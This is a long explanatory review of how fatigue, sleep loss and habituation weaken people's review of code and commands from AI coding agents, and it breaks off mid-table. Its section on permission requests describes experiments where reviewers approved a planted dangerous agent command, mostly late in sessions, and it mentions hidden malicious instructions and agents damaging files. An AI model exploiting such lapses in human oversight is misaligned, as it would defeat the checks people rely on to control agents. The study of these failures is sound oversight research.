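One long sleep at the weekend may not make up for a week of short nights. Kayser and colleagues report that a single night's sleep can restore performance after total sleep loss, but that people need several nights to recover from a run of short ones. *Dynamics of recovery sleep from chronic sleep restriction* describes a study in which people spent four hours in bed for five nights and then had a recovery night of up to ten hours. The longer the recovery night, the better they did at staying awake and at quick mental work,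 but their vigilant attention did not follow the same pattern.

A single short night has smaller measured effects outside the laboratory. Fucci and colleagues cite a study that compared sleep records from more than 31,000 people with how fast they typed and clicked on the search engine Bing. After one night of less than six hours, people were up to 4% slower than after seven to nine hours. After two such nights in a row, they could take six days to recover fully. A 4% slowdown would matter little in code review unless it also reflected poorer attention.

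### Feeling no worse while performing worse

Van Dongen and colleagues also asked participants how sleepy they felt. Ratings rose after the first short nights but then increased only slightly, while lapses kept growing. The ratings did not clearly distinguish the four-hour group from the six-hour group, although the four-hour group performed much worse. Participants knew they were sleepier than usual but seemed largely unaware that their performance was still declining.

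Suppose a developer has slept six hours a night for ten nights and, at half past eleven, has one more agent-written change to approve. The developer has felt about equally tired since the third night, when reviewing seemed to go well, and reasonably concludes that it will go well again. By the model above, however, the excess time awake has grown from about 6 hours to about 22 over that week.

A developer working alone has to rely mostly on how alert they feel. A colleague might notice a careless comment or suggest leaving the change until morning. Mistakes in earlier reviews would also be a warning, but a missed defect may take weeks to surface. Approving the change is also the quickest way to get to bed, so a tired developer has a motive to believe they are still alert enough to review it.

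People can probably recognise the effects of a sleepless night, as the comments from Fucci's students suggest. They are more likely to misjudge the effects of moderate sleep loss, which can continue for weeks and come to seem normal.

Hours slept over the past week are a better guide to impairment than how tired someone feels, but only a rough one. Van Dongen, Baynard and Maislin found that lost sleep consistently impairs some people more than others (*Systematic Interindividual Differences in Neurobehavioral Impairment from Sleep Loss*, 2004). After the same six-hour nights, one reviewer could therefore be nearly unaffected while another is unfit to approve a risky change.

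### Noticing and correcting errors

The psychomotor vigilance task differs greatly from code review, because reviewers can reread a line after a lapse. Kayser and colleagues cite more relevant evidence that people become worse at detecting and correcting errors the longer they have been awake. Experiments on this usually ask people to catch their own slips in quick tasks, whereas a reviewer looks for somebody else's mistakes at their own pace. Still, both involve comparing what is there with what should be there and then acting on the difference, which a reviewer fails to do when they notice a problem but let it pass.

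Sleep loss harms flexible thinking, such as dealing with an unexpected problem, more than it harms tasks with logical rules, according to Kayser and colleagues. If this holds for code review, lost sleep would most impair the search for unfamiliar defects, which automated checks are also less likely to catch.

The same review describes experiments in which sleep-deprived people made more mistakes and slowed down more when switching between two tasks. Operators who run several agents constantly switch between tasks. Other participants found it harder to stop a response they had begun, in one case after a single night without sleep. A reviewer who has approved a long series of good changes might approve the next one before they finish reading it, although those experiments did not involve reading code.

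Fucci and colleagues also say that a known effect of sleep loss is persisting with ineffective solutions. This could prolong an agent session, because a tired operator may keep asking for the same failed fix when a rested one would stop and read the code. *The Role of Sleep and the Effects of Sleep Loss* also lists poorer judgment and poorer evaluation of risk, which both matter when deciding whether a change needs a second reviewer.

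Most of these experiments kept participants awake for at least one whole night, and some for much longer (55 hours in one). Researchers favour total deprivation because it produces large effects quickly, so there is less evidence on complex thinking after a week of six-hour nights than on lapses. For software work, Fucci and colleagues propose repeating their experiment over a working week of reduced sleep. A code review version would have the same people review comparable changes with planted defects after normal and short nights, and would count false alarms as well as misses.

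### Defects by hour of the day

Researchers can use project records to study real developers at night. In *Do Time of Day and Developer Experience Affect Commit Bugginess?*, Eyolfson, Tan and Lam (2011) examined the Linux kernel and the PostgreSQL database. They searched for commits whose descriptions contained the word "fix", traced the lines each fix changed back to the commit that had last altered them, and counted that earlier commit as buggy.

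*Correlations between Bugginess and Time-Based Commit Characteristics*, a follow-up by Eyolfson, Tan and Lam, added the Xorg server, which handles graphics on many Linux machines. The share of buggy commits was above average between midnight and 4 a.m. in all three projects, and below average in the morning.

| Project | All commits | Midnight to 4 a.m. | 8 a.m. to noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | 25.6% | 29.4% | 22.6% |
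| PostgreSQL | 24.3% | 26.5% | 19.8% |
| Xorg server | 20.3% | 24.1% | 18.0% |

The late-night rates are 9% to 19% higher than the projects' averages. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the researchers state that the results do not show causation.

The largest problem is that the time of a commit does not show how long its author has been awake. *Morning or Evening?* (2021) points out that late commits in open-source projects may come from people who naturally work better in the evening, or from volunteers who have already done a day's work elsewhere. In the Linux kernel, commits between 5 and 8 a.m. were less buggy than average. Some of the people who made them may have been up all night, but others had presumably just woken up.

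Different people also commit at different hours. Linux developers with less than two years on the project made more of the commits between midnight and 2 a.m., and about 30% of their commits were buggy, compared with 21% for more senior developers. Inexperience cannot fully explain the late-night bugs, because late commits were buggier within both groups, but a two-year cutoff is a crude way to compare developers. The 2011 paper also identified 49 Linux developers who made at least 85% of their commits during weekday office hours, and their commits were slightly buggier than average. Evidently, the developer and the type of work mattered as well as the hour. The most useful comparison would be between each developer's late commits and the same developer's usual ones, which Eyolfson and colleagues left for future work.

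Developers may also stay up to finish large or urgent changes, which would contain more bugs at any hour. The timestamp records only when they finished, so they may have written the faulty line on a previous afternoon. Between 13% and 25% of the commits that the bug-finding method identified as fixes were not fixes, and it missed about 30% of the real ones.

PostgreSQL comes closest to showing how approval varies with the time of day, because only 34 people could add changes to the project and most of the changes they added were by someone else. The timestamp therefore usually records when a committer gave final approval, after others had reviewed the change. The percentage of commits that were buggy was 2.2 points above average late at night, or about one extra buggy commit in 45. In the 2011 paper, Eyolfson and colleagues took this as a sign that tired developers miss unusual cases in their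 final review, although they had just declined to speculate about causes. The follow-up omits this suggestion. Another possible explanation is that committers handled different changes at night.

Commits did not consistently get buggier towards Friday in the projects studied, although they should have if lost sleep built up over the working week and caused many bugs. An earlier study of the web browser Mozilla and the programming tool Eclipse found that Friday's commits were the buggiest, but the worst day was Monday in the Linux kernel and Sunday in PostgreSQL, and no day stood out in Xorg. This is a weak test, since many people also stay up late at weekends.

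Results for the hour of day vary as well. *Understanding Work Rhythms in Software Development and Their Effects on Technical Performance* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of a commercial project in which the error rate peaked at 8 p.m. Working at that hour would not by itself leave many developers short of sleep.

Clock changes avoid some of these problems because they disturb everyone's sleep at once, whether or not they like to work late. *Productivity losses in the transition to Daylight Saving Time* (Dickinson and Waddell, 2023) compared GitHub users' activity before and after the clocks went forward. Daily activity recovered after two days, but activity in the early working hours stayed lower for up to two weeks. According to the University of Oregon's *Daylight saving time linked to lost worker productivity*, the study covered 174,505 people and found no similar loss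 when the clocks went back in the autumn. A separate analysis of GitHub data, described in a seminar abstract from the research institute LISER, found that developers also took on simpler tasks after clock changes. These results concern the amount and difficulty of work rather than errors, and a developer who does less on a tired morning may even introduce fewer defects.

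## What reviewers of AI-written code say tires them

Experiments on sleep and attention show how tired people perform, but not why reviewing an agent's code might be especially tiring. To find out, researchers have collected what reviewers write online, and have interviewed and surveyed them. Reviewers complain mainly about how much code there is and how hard it is to work out what it is for.

### A model built from blogs and Reddit threads

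Agarwal and colleagues gathered 38,709 public documents that mention code review: 31,079 Reddit threads and 7,630 web articles, such as engineering blogs and company write-ups. They filtered out irrelevant and older material and drew a random sample of 3,100 from 2025 and 2026. Three copies of a Google language model labelled the claims in each document and attached a quotation to every label. One copy had neutral instructions, the second had instructions to look for ways AI might erode review, and the third had instructions to look for ways AI might strengthen it.

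The researchers used the resulting 4,838 labels to build a causal model, largely by hand, with 26 factors and 67 links between them. They sometimes started with a link they expected and searched the quotations for support or contradiction. The model describes what practitioners believe, and they present it as a proposal for others to test. Early adopters and companies with something to sell write a disproportionate share of the kind of material quoted, and AI may have written some of it.

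In the researchers' model, agents produce more code, which gives reviewers more to read, and they may skim to keep up. The heavier load also lowers their motivation, defined as willingness to do the job well. The extra reviewing tires them and leaves less time to write code, which many enjoy more. Less motivated reviewers then read less closely.

This groups exhausted reviewers with fed-up ones, although they need different remedies. Rest should help an exhausted reviewer, but someone who dislikes spending all day on review will still dislike it when rested.

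One practitioner reported feeling more drained after reading AI-generated code for a few hours than after writing code for twice as long. This compares reading with writing, so it doesn't show that an agent's code is more tiring to review than a colleague's.

### Reconstructing the intent

Agent code in particular might take more effort to review because its intent is often lost, as Osmani noted. According to Agarwal and colleagues, practitioners say reconstructing that intent slows them down. They also find reviewing the code more draining. Even when they try hard, they may miss defects because they have no reliable standard to judge the code against.

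Suppose an agent writes code that cancels unpaid orders after 24 hours, when the shop wanted 48. The code runs without errors, and any tests the agent wrote probably expect 24 hours too. A reviewer who infers the purpose from the code will conclude that it works. To catch the mistake, they have to find the 48-hour rule elsewhere, such as in the original request.

Lost intent mostly burdens later reviewers, who did not write the prompt, and showing it to them could help. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) reports an eye-tracking experiment in which 32 software practitioners reviewed code with labels that included the supposed prompt. Fourteen used the prompt, either as a requirement to check the code against or as an explanation of what the code did. But each label contained only one short prompt, and a reviewer might have to read dozens to understand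 the result of a long agent session.

### Fatigue and shallow review at one company

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, studied reviewers at a large multinational software company. They interviewed 24 developers, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads. In July and August 2026, they also emailed a survey to 28,130 randomly selected people who had recently commented on code there, and 2,590 (about 9%) responded.

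The fatigue figures come from only 322 of these respondents. The survey gave different questions to different people, and only those who had worked as developers before AI-assisted coding could compare the two periods. The table shows some of their answers but omits people who were neutral or saw no change.

| Compared with before AI-assisted coding | Agree, or more often | Disagree, or less often | Clear difference? |
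|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests are too large | 60% | 13% | Yes |
| Authors cannot explain a change | 49% | 26% | Yes |
| I feel more mentally drained by review | 56% | 24% | Yes |
| I have less patience and focus for review | 53% | 19% | Yes |
| My review is less thorough than I wanted | 47% | 19% | Yes |
| Review affects my other work | 32% | 21% | Weak |
| I lack the author's reasoning | 31% | 33% | No |
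| Review is less useful for understanding the codebase | 43% | 38% | No |

Asked separately about their current work, 28% of respondents said review affected their other responsibilities at least half the time. One interviewee said developers keep asking, "When do I do my own work?"

Newman and colleagues describe how these complaints lead to one another. Agents produce more and larger pull requests, and some authors submit code they do not understand. Each change takes longer to review, while more changes arrive and authors press for approval. Reviewers become tired and impatient, and they skim changes or approve them without really reviewing them. One interviewee said, "I no longer had patience to sit and read line by line". Defects and poorly understood code build up, and the team has to deal with them later.

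The survey supports the beginning of this chain better than the end. The evidence for later debt comes mainly from interviewees who had noticed small regressions and constant patches. The researchers also don't show that the people who felt most drained were the ones whose reviews became less thorough. A heavier load could have caused both, without fatigue leading to shallow review. The question about "patience and focus" is also ambiguous, because a reviewer can be impatient with agent code and still concentrate on it.

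The evidence that the intent behind a change gets lost is mixed. Of those surveyed, 56% said they put more effort than before into checking that a change solves the right problem, and 15% disagreed. But 47% said that descriptions lacked necessary context less often than before, and 20% said more often. Reviewers may be recovering the intent by doing extra work. Agents may also write fuller descriptions that still leave out the reasons for a change, as some interviewees complained.

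The interviews probably overstate the typical reviewer's difficulties. Interviewees complained that agent code repeated the same mistakes and that authors ignored their comments, but survey respondents said both happened less often than before.

### "Brain fry" and overseeing AI

*When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) is a *Harvard Business Review* article on mental fatigue from AI across many occupations. It describes a Boston Consulting Group (BCG) survey of 1,488 US workers at large companies. Search Engine Journal dates the survey to January 2026.

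The researchers use "AI brain fry" to mean mental tiredness from using or overseeing AI tools more than one's mind can handle. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of AI users said they had experienced this. ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* puts the figure at 18% in software engineering and 26% in marketing.

People can answer yes after a single bad afternoon, so the percentage doesn't show how often they feel this way. To answer yes, they also have to decide that AI caused their fatigue, when a deadline or a poor night's sleep may have contributed.

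Directly overseeing agents was the most tiring use of AI. People whose jobs involved a lot of it reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than people whose jobs involved little. *'AI brain fry' is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives reading and interpreting a model's text as an example of high-oversight work. Code review is much closer to that than to letting an agent handle administrative tasks.

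People with brain fry also reported 11% more minor errors and 39% more major ones than people without it, according to UNLEASH's *Your employees have AI brain fry & it's affecting your business* (2026). The 39% could mean seven major errors a year instead of five, or 70 instead of 50. People were recalling errors from any part of their job, and exhausted people might remember more of their errors or fail to notice some. People who oversee many agents also have more chances to make mistakes, whether or not they are tired.

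The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits* notes that BCG advises companies on adopting AI. It also reports that people who used AI to replace repetitive tasks had 15% lower burnout scores, so how people use AI seems to matter.

### Suspicious reviewers

Some reviewers are sceptical of agent code and read it more closely. One practitioner treats it as the work of "a junior dev who's super confident, but only moderately competent". Agarwal and colleagues include this scepticism in their model as a counterweight to the polished appearance of AI-written code, which can make reviewers less careful. In the model, sceptical reviewers catch more defects but take longer.

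Many developers say they review AI-generated code differently. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Only 7% said they reviewed pull requests with a lot of AI-generated code in roughly the same way as others, and 57% said they paid more attention to whether such changes were unnecessarily large or complex.

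The eye-tracking experiment by Khojah and colleagues tested whether suspicion changes how people read code. Participants reviewed four Python files, with up to ten minutes for each. Humans wrote all the code, but labels attributed parts of it to a fictional AI tool. The researchers varied which parts had labels so they could compare how different participants read the same lines with and without a label.

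Participants looked at labelled code for longer, by about a third for one six-line passage and 60% for a more complex 25-line passage. But their eyes moved in jumps of about the same length, whereas more detailed reading usually involves shorter jumps. The researchers concluded that participants had not read the labelled code more thoroughly, although many said they had.

That conclusion may be too pessimistic. The researchers cite an earlier study in which people who looked at faulty code for longer found more bugs, so the extra time could have been useful. They planted faults in the files but did not count how many of those faults people found. The labels also highlighted the code and displayed a prompt, and either could have held people's attention without making them suspicious.

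Trust can also change what reviewers look for. A test manager in the experiment expected fewer logical errors from AI than from people, so they concentrated on the quality of the labelled code. Other participants distrusted AI's logic and checked it more carefully. A reviewer's general attitude to AI is therefore a poor predictor of which defects they will catch.

Scepticism could itself tire reviewers. An interviewee in the study by Newman and colleagues used to review reliable coworkers' code less rigorously, but now feels that every pull request needs as much scrutiny as an intern's. Reading this closely may catch more defects in each change, but it also lengthens the review queue.

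### Reports of less strain

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% said agents had reduced their workload and 72% said tasks took less mental effort. Yet 59% rated understanding and reviewing code they had not written as very or extremely demanding. Half of all respondents reported a lighter workload but also rated at least five of ten supervision activities as highly demanding.

These answers are compatible, because an agent can save its operator hours of writing and still leave them the most tiring part of the job. Later reviewers may be worse off because they get more code to check without saving any effort on writing it, although they benefit when they use agents for their own programming.

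Other accounts suggest that complaints are common but not universal. In *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026), 63 software professionals said AI made their work harder to understand, control or maintain, and 59 described extra work or greater demands, while 13 reported no difficulty. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 78% of those asked about using AI for review thought it had improved the quality of their reviews, and 4% thought it had made them worse. But people who used AI for review did not find it easier to keep up with the volume.

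### Feeling drained and missing defects

Self-reports are useful for learning which parts of the work people find hard and whether they are losing patience with it, but they are much weaker evidence of how many defects people miss. A tired reviewer can compensate by slowing down or leaving a difficult change until morning, while someone who feels alert may overlook a serious bug. In both the sleep-restriction experiment by Van Dongen and colleagues and the code review study by Baum and colleagues, people's sense of their own condition was a poor guide to their performance.

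Reports of specific behaviour deserve more weight than reports of feelings, because reviewers usually know whether they skipped a file, even if they cannot know what was wrong with it. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 35% of respondents said that at least half the time they had not reviewed as thoroughly as they wanted. That is a more direct sign of missed defects than any rating of fatigue, though some of those reviews may have been of sound code.

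The surveys provide even less evidence about session length. The typical respondent in the same study spent six to ten hours a week on review, or about one to two hours per working day. Many therefore felt more drained even though they didn't review for most of the day, but other work may have tired them. Khojah and colleagues found no clear change from the first review to the fourth in how long people looked at code, but the sessions lasted only about an hour.

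Wu and colleagues came closest to linking strain with risky approvals. Half of their respondents agreed that they sometimes approved agent code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. People were somewhat more likely to agree if they found it demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks (correlation 0.24) or to handle approval requests and other interruptions (0.22). The other eight supervision activities showed no clear link, even reviewing unfamiliar code, which more people rated as highly demanding than any other activity. The correlations are weak and cannot show which came first, but they suggest divided attention may matter more than how tiring the reading feels.

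## Falling scrutiny in repeated reviews of agent code

Surveys capture only what reviewers notice about their own work. GitHub records the date and outcome of every review on public projects, so researchers can also check whether people treat agent code differently after reviewing a lot of it.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests by coding agents. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests, with 11,429 reviews in total between January and July 2025. As these reviewers gained experience, they approved more and commented less. They may have become less careful or had less time, or the agents' code may have improved.

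### Approvals, comments and delays

The researchers put each person's reviews in date order and split them at the midpoint. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the early half to 36.8% in the late half. When they divided the reviews into ten parts instead, the rate rose from 27.9% in the first to 42.4% in the last. Approval rates rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28%, and did not change for the rest.

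The rates look low because the researchers counted every GitHub review, whether the reviewer approved the change, requested changes or only commented. The last two rows of the table can be derived from the first two.

| Outcome | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Only commented | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Approved, as a share of reviews with a verdict | 71% | 88% |

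With this way of counting, the approval rate can rise even if reviewers let through exactly the same changes. Someone who comments on a pull request and approves it the next day has one approval in two reviews. If they later approve such changes straight away, their rate doubles from 50% to 100%. Dropped comments can't explain the whole rise, however, because requests for changes also halved. (The paper gives the same fall, from 11.2% to 5.6%, for the early and late halves, but its figures for the ten parts imply a smaller one, from about 8.9% to 6.7%.)

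Between the first and last tenths, average comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The median delay between a pull request being opened and reviewed rose from 3.9 hours in the early half to 13.5 in the late half. Most of this delay is probably waiting. A reviewer who spends five minutes in the morning reading a pull request opened the previous evening may record a delay of thirteen hours. Yu and colleagues infer that agent changes waited longer and then got less active reading, but they did not measure reading time.

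### Calendar time, change size and human-written code

Reviewers might have become more approving during 2025 regardless of how many agent changes they had reviewed. To test this, the researchers fitted a separate statistical model for each of 343 reviewers, predicting approval from both the date and the number of reviews so far. Approval rose with experience for 65% of them and with date for 46%. This is weak evidence that experience is the cause, because a reviewer's experience increases with time. The model can barely separate the two for someone who reviews at a steady pace, and the median reviewer supplied only 17 reviews.

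The median size of agent pull requests did not fall, so reviewers were not simply getting smaller changes. But two changes of the same size can differ greatly in quality.

The most informative control is human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January, reviewers approved agent changes less often than human ones (30.7% against 37.8%). By June, approval of human changes had fallen to 29.1%, while approval of agent changes had risen to about 10 points above that. Reviewers were therefore not becoming more lenient about all code. This comparison pools all reviewers, since only 26 had enough agent reviews in both periods to measure how each person changed. It can't show whether the growing preference for agent code was deserved.

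The rise was clear only for GitHub's Copilot, at 9.1 points. For Devin, Codex and Cursor, the margins of error include no change. Among people who reviewed more than one agent, approval rose by 9 to 10 points for Copilot, Codex and Devin. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewers had changed, since an improvement in one agent would not affect approval of the others. But all of these agents received updates during 2025, so they could all have improved.

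### More code for each reviewer

A heavier workload could lead reviewers to comment less on agent code even if their attitude to agents hasn't changed. If workload is the cause, they should also comment less on human-written code. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found that comments on human-written code did become sparser in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. They compared merged pull requests from early 2024, when they detected no AI use, with those from late 2025 to June 2026.

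By the end of that period, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their 2024 level on changes with traces of AI use, and to 46% on changes without traces. Some of the latter were probably AI-written too, since the detection method finds only AI use that leaves a trace. The share of changes without traces that received a human review stayed at about 80%, but reviewers left fewer comments for the amount of code.

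Over the same period, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. If reviewers had written the same number of comments on 2.83 times as much code, comments per line would have fallen to 35% of their earlier level. That is very close to the measured fall, although total code may have grown at a different rate from the median contributor's output.

This makes workload a good explanation for thinner commenting, at least in these projects. It fits the approval figures less well, because Yu and colleagues found that approval rose for agent code and fell for human code, whereas overloaded reviewers might approve both more readily.

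### Justified trust or habituation

Yu and colleagues favour habituation, made worse by a growing workload, as the explanation for why approvals rose and comments fell. They argue that reviewers who had only learned to trust the agents would have approved more changes but inspected them as closely as before. Because comments fell, they conclude that inspection probably declined too.

However, the number of comments is a poor measure of inspection, because a reviewer who reads every line of a sound change may have nothing to write. The rested reviewer from the earlier example flags 80% of defective changes and 10% of sound ones. The table shows this reviewer's results for 1,000 changes when the agent's defect rate falls from 10% to 4%, alongside those of a habituated reviewer who faces the original defect rate. The habituated reviewer has the same sensitivity but a higher response criterion,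 and flags 72% of defective changes and about 6% of sound ones.

| Situation | Defective changes | Changes flagged | Changes approved | Defective changes approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 170 | 830 | 20 |
| Agent improves, reviewer stays the same | 40 | 128 | 872 | 8 |
| Agent stays the same, reviewer habituates | 100 | 128 | 872 | 28 |

When the agent improves, the reviewer who stays equally careful approves more changes and objects to a quarter fewer. The habituated reviewer has the same record of approvals and objections but lets through more than three times as many defective changes as the careful one.

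A sensible reviewer might read less closely as defects become rarer, since each hour of reading then prevents fewer bugs. Teams can also add a frequent complaint to the agent's written instructions so that reviewers no longer need to repeat it. So even a real decline in inspection would not prove that reviewers trusted the agents too much.

Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most (correlation −0.56). The researchers treat this as evidence for habituation, but better code would produce the same pattern. Part of the correlation also comes from how the researchers counted reviews, because replacing a comment-only review with an approval automatically raises the approval figure and lowers the comment figure.

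Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly measure the quality of agent code over time, and that rising approval would be rational if the agents had improved. They consider the fall in comments too large for this explanation, but how large a fall would be reasonable depends on how much the code improved, which is unknown.

### The quality of the remaining comments

In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) tested whether habituated reviewers write vaguer comments as well as fewer. In 10,104 comments by the same reviewers, they measured the variety of words, the unpredictability of the wording, references to specific code, and whether a comment asked a question or proposed an action. None of the four measures declined consistently as reviewers gained experience.

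Comment length also hardly changed, at 17.6 words in the first tenth of reviews and 17.5 in the last. The fall in total words per review, which the earlier paper reported as further evidence of declining effort, therefore mostly reflects the smaller number of comments and adds little new evidence.

These results are weak evidence against habituation, but the measures are crude. A trivial question about a variable's name could score well on all of them. They also don't show whether a reviewer missed a serious problem. A habituated reviewer might still write specific comments about whatever they noticed.

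The follow-up did find that each person's later comments differed from their earlier ones more than they would if the same comments were randomly shuffled. The researchers propose using this difference to monitor habituation, but it could simply mean that people had moved on to other parts of the project. A classifier based on such differences scored 0.74 at recognising late comments, only slightly better than the 0.71 achieved by labelling every comment as late.

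The follow-up also reports that approval rose with experience, but it used the same reviews as the first paper, and two of its three authors worked on both, so it is not independent confirmation.

### Defects found after approval

Neither paper measured how many defects reviewers had missed. According to the follow-up, defect rates after merging would be the cleanest test, but AIDev doesn't include them. But in *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett traced later fixes to pull requests from AIDev. Within 30 days, 4.5% of merged agent pull requests had received a verified fix, and about half of the fixes arrived in the first week.

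Combining the two approaches would show whether reviewers' approvals became less reliable. If trust was justified, changes that reviewers approved late in their record should have needed no more fixes than those they approved early. If the fix rate rose, habituation or overload would be more likely. Roughly 3,800 of the 11,429 reviews were approvals, so a fix rate of 4.5% might yield about 170 fixes. That would be enough to detect a large change, but probably not a small one.

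Existing figures suggest that the trust was not fully deserved. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that in the first half of 2025, agent pull requests were more likely to need a fix than human ones from the same projects. Yet by June, reviewers were approving agent code more readily. This evidence is only indirect, because the two studies covered somewhat different sets of projects and a reviewer may request changes to a human's code to teach its author something.

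Takerngsaksiri and colleagues provide another reason not to treat comments as a measure of care. Across all projects, agent changes that later needed a fix had received slightly fewer comments and other review entries. Within the same project, the relationship reversed, and a change with ten times as many entries had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix. Rahman and colleagues found the same pattern for comments on individual files. Within projects, time under review had no clear relationship with later fixes.

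Other studies have run automatic scanners on approved code. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) scanned 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents and found that the fixes had introduced new problems, mostly poor structure and less often outright bugs. This confirms that approval doesn't guarantee quality, but it doesn't show whether reviewers let more problems through over time.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) draws on almost 18,000 agent sessions that open-source developers agreed to share. When the agent wrote nearly all the committed code, users kept 65.0% of its lines, compared with 55.9% when they shared the writing. The researchers note that this could reflect better output or less scrutiny. A security scanner found about 3.2 times as many new vulnerabilities per committed line in the code that agents wrote almost alone. That makes better output a less convincing explanation, although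 scanners raise false alarms and people may use agents differently on different kinds of projects.

### Permission requests during a session

AIDev reviewers' behaviour changed over months. Since the median reviewer had only 17 reviews, the "late" half of a reviewer's record could begin with the ninth or tenth review. The data don't show how long anyone had been working before approving a change, so they provide no direct evidence about fatigue after several hours with an agent.

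Permission requests provide more evidence from within sessions. A coding agent can ask the operator for approval before running a command that could delete files or send data elsewhere. Approving commands differs from reviewing code, but the same operator makes similar repeated decisions in both.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. High approval rates are weak evidence of carelessness, because a careful operator should also approve 97% of requests if 97% are harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, so they do not approve everything, although a plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command does.

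In an experiment by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers worked with an agent in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

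This is the closest evidence so far to measuring how missed problems vary with the length of an agent session. It resembles Molloy and Parasuraman's single-failure experiment, in which people doing several tasks were less likely to notice a late failure. However, session length was measured in requests, and the published summary doesn't say how many hours the testers had worked. Someone who approves every request immediately also reaches the fiftieth sooner than someone who reads each command. If Anthropic did not randomize where the dangerous command appeared, the late group may have contained more people who were careless from the start.

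Even if the fall is real, tiredness is only one possible cause. After 50 harmless requests, a tester has good reason to expect another harmless one. Each person saw only one dangerous command, and Anthropic reported no false-alarm rate, so the results can't show whether testers became worse at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones or needed stronger evidence before flagging one. The testers also had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic used the study to justify replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people perform poorly. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant requests wear people down, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that the automatic check stops hidden malicious instructions.

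Players of a browser game described in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* missed about a third of the threats, compared with 86% in Anthropic's experiment. They knew that some commands would be malicious, and about 34% were. The difference fits the laboratory finding that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, although the two studies also used different commands and participants. Players missed more threats towards the end of each run, but they were racing a clock by then, so haste could be the reason.

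How people approve an agent's actions is also a poor guide to how carefully they review its code. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of people who carefully reviewed most or all agent-written code often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of other respondents. That difference could easily be due to chance. Respondents who knew of a security incident were more likely to approve actions without a close look, even after the researchers adjusted for agent use.

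Many operators stop approving individual commands as they gain experience. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those with about 750. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They may have moved from checking each step to watching for problems. They may also have interrupted more because someone who no longer receives approval requests has to interrupt the agent to stop it.

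Switching off approval is also risky. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31 reports, the approval request did not make clear what the command would do, so even a fully alert user could have approved it by mistake.

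### Planted defects in agent code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested people on agent-written code with known defects. Each of 36 participants completed six short programming tasks with an agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one with a defect that caused a visible test failure, and one with a silent defect that the tests didn't catch. In one task, for example, the agent's billing code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

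Participants found and fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51%) in the second. Between rounds, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had performed. Scrutiny can therefore improve during a session, at least over six short tasks. Feedback is a likely reason, as it was in Mackworth's experiments, although practice may also have helped.

Participants who missed a defect had usually checked the code. In 65 of the 71 tasks with silent defects, participants went beyond running the required tests. They often reran an example or asked the agent to check its own work, but neither would necessarily expose the defect. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the defect and 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it. Yet in 79% of the tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five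 out of five.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the next task, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct solution came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

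## Workflow safeguards and the evidence for them

In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed nearly twice the share of silent defects after seeing how their first solutions had performed. Researchers have tested few other safeguards on people checking agent code, even in small studies. Most of the evidence for the rest comes from studies of display monitoring, factories and hospitals. A team also has to match the safeguard to the reason its reviewers miss defects.

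### Breaks and limits on sitting length

A break is the obvious remedy for the effects of time on task, but how well it works depends on what people do during it. Helton and Russell (2015), in *Rest is best*, had students watch small ovals flash on a screen, one every 1.2 seconds, and press a key when an oval appeared slightly further from the centre than usual. After a few minutes, some students rested for 106 seconds while a countdown showed the time left. Others did a different task or carried on with the ovals.

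The table gives results from the larger of two experiments, with 521 students. The sensitivity measure, A′, runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination.

| During the interruption | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rested | 0.860 | 0.913 |
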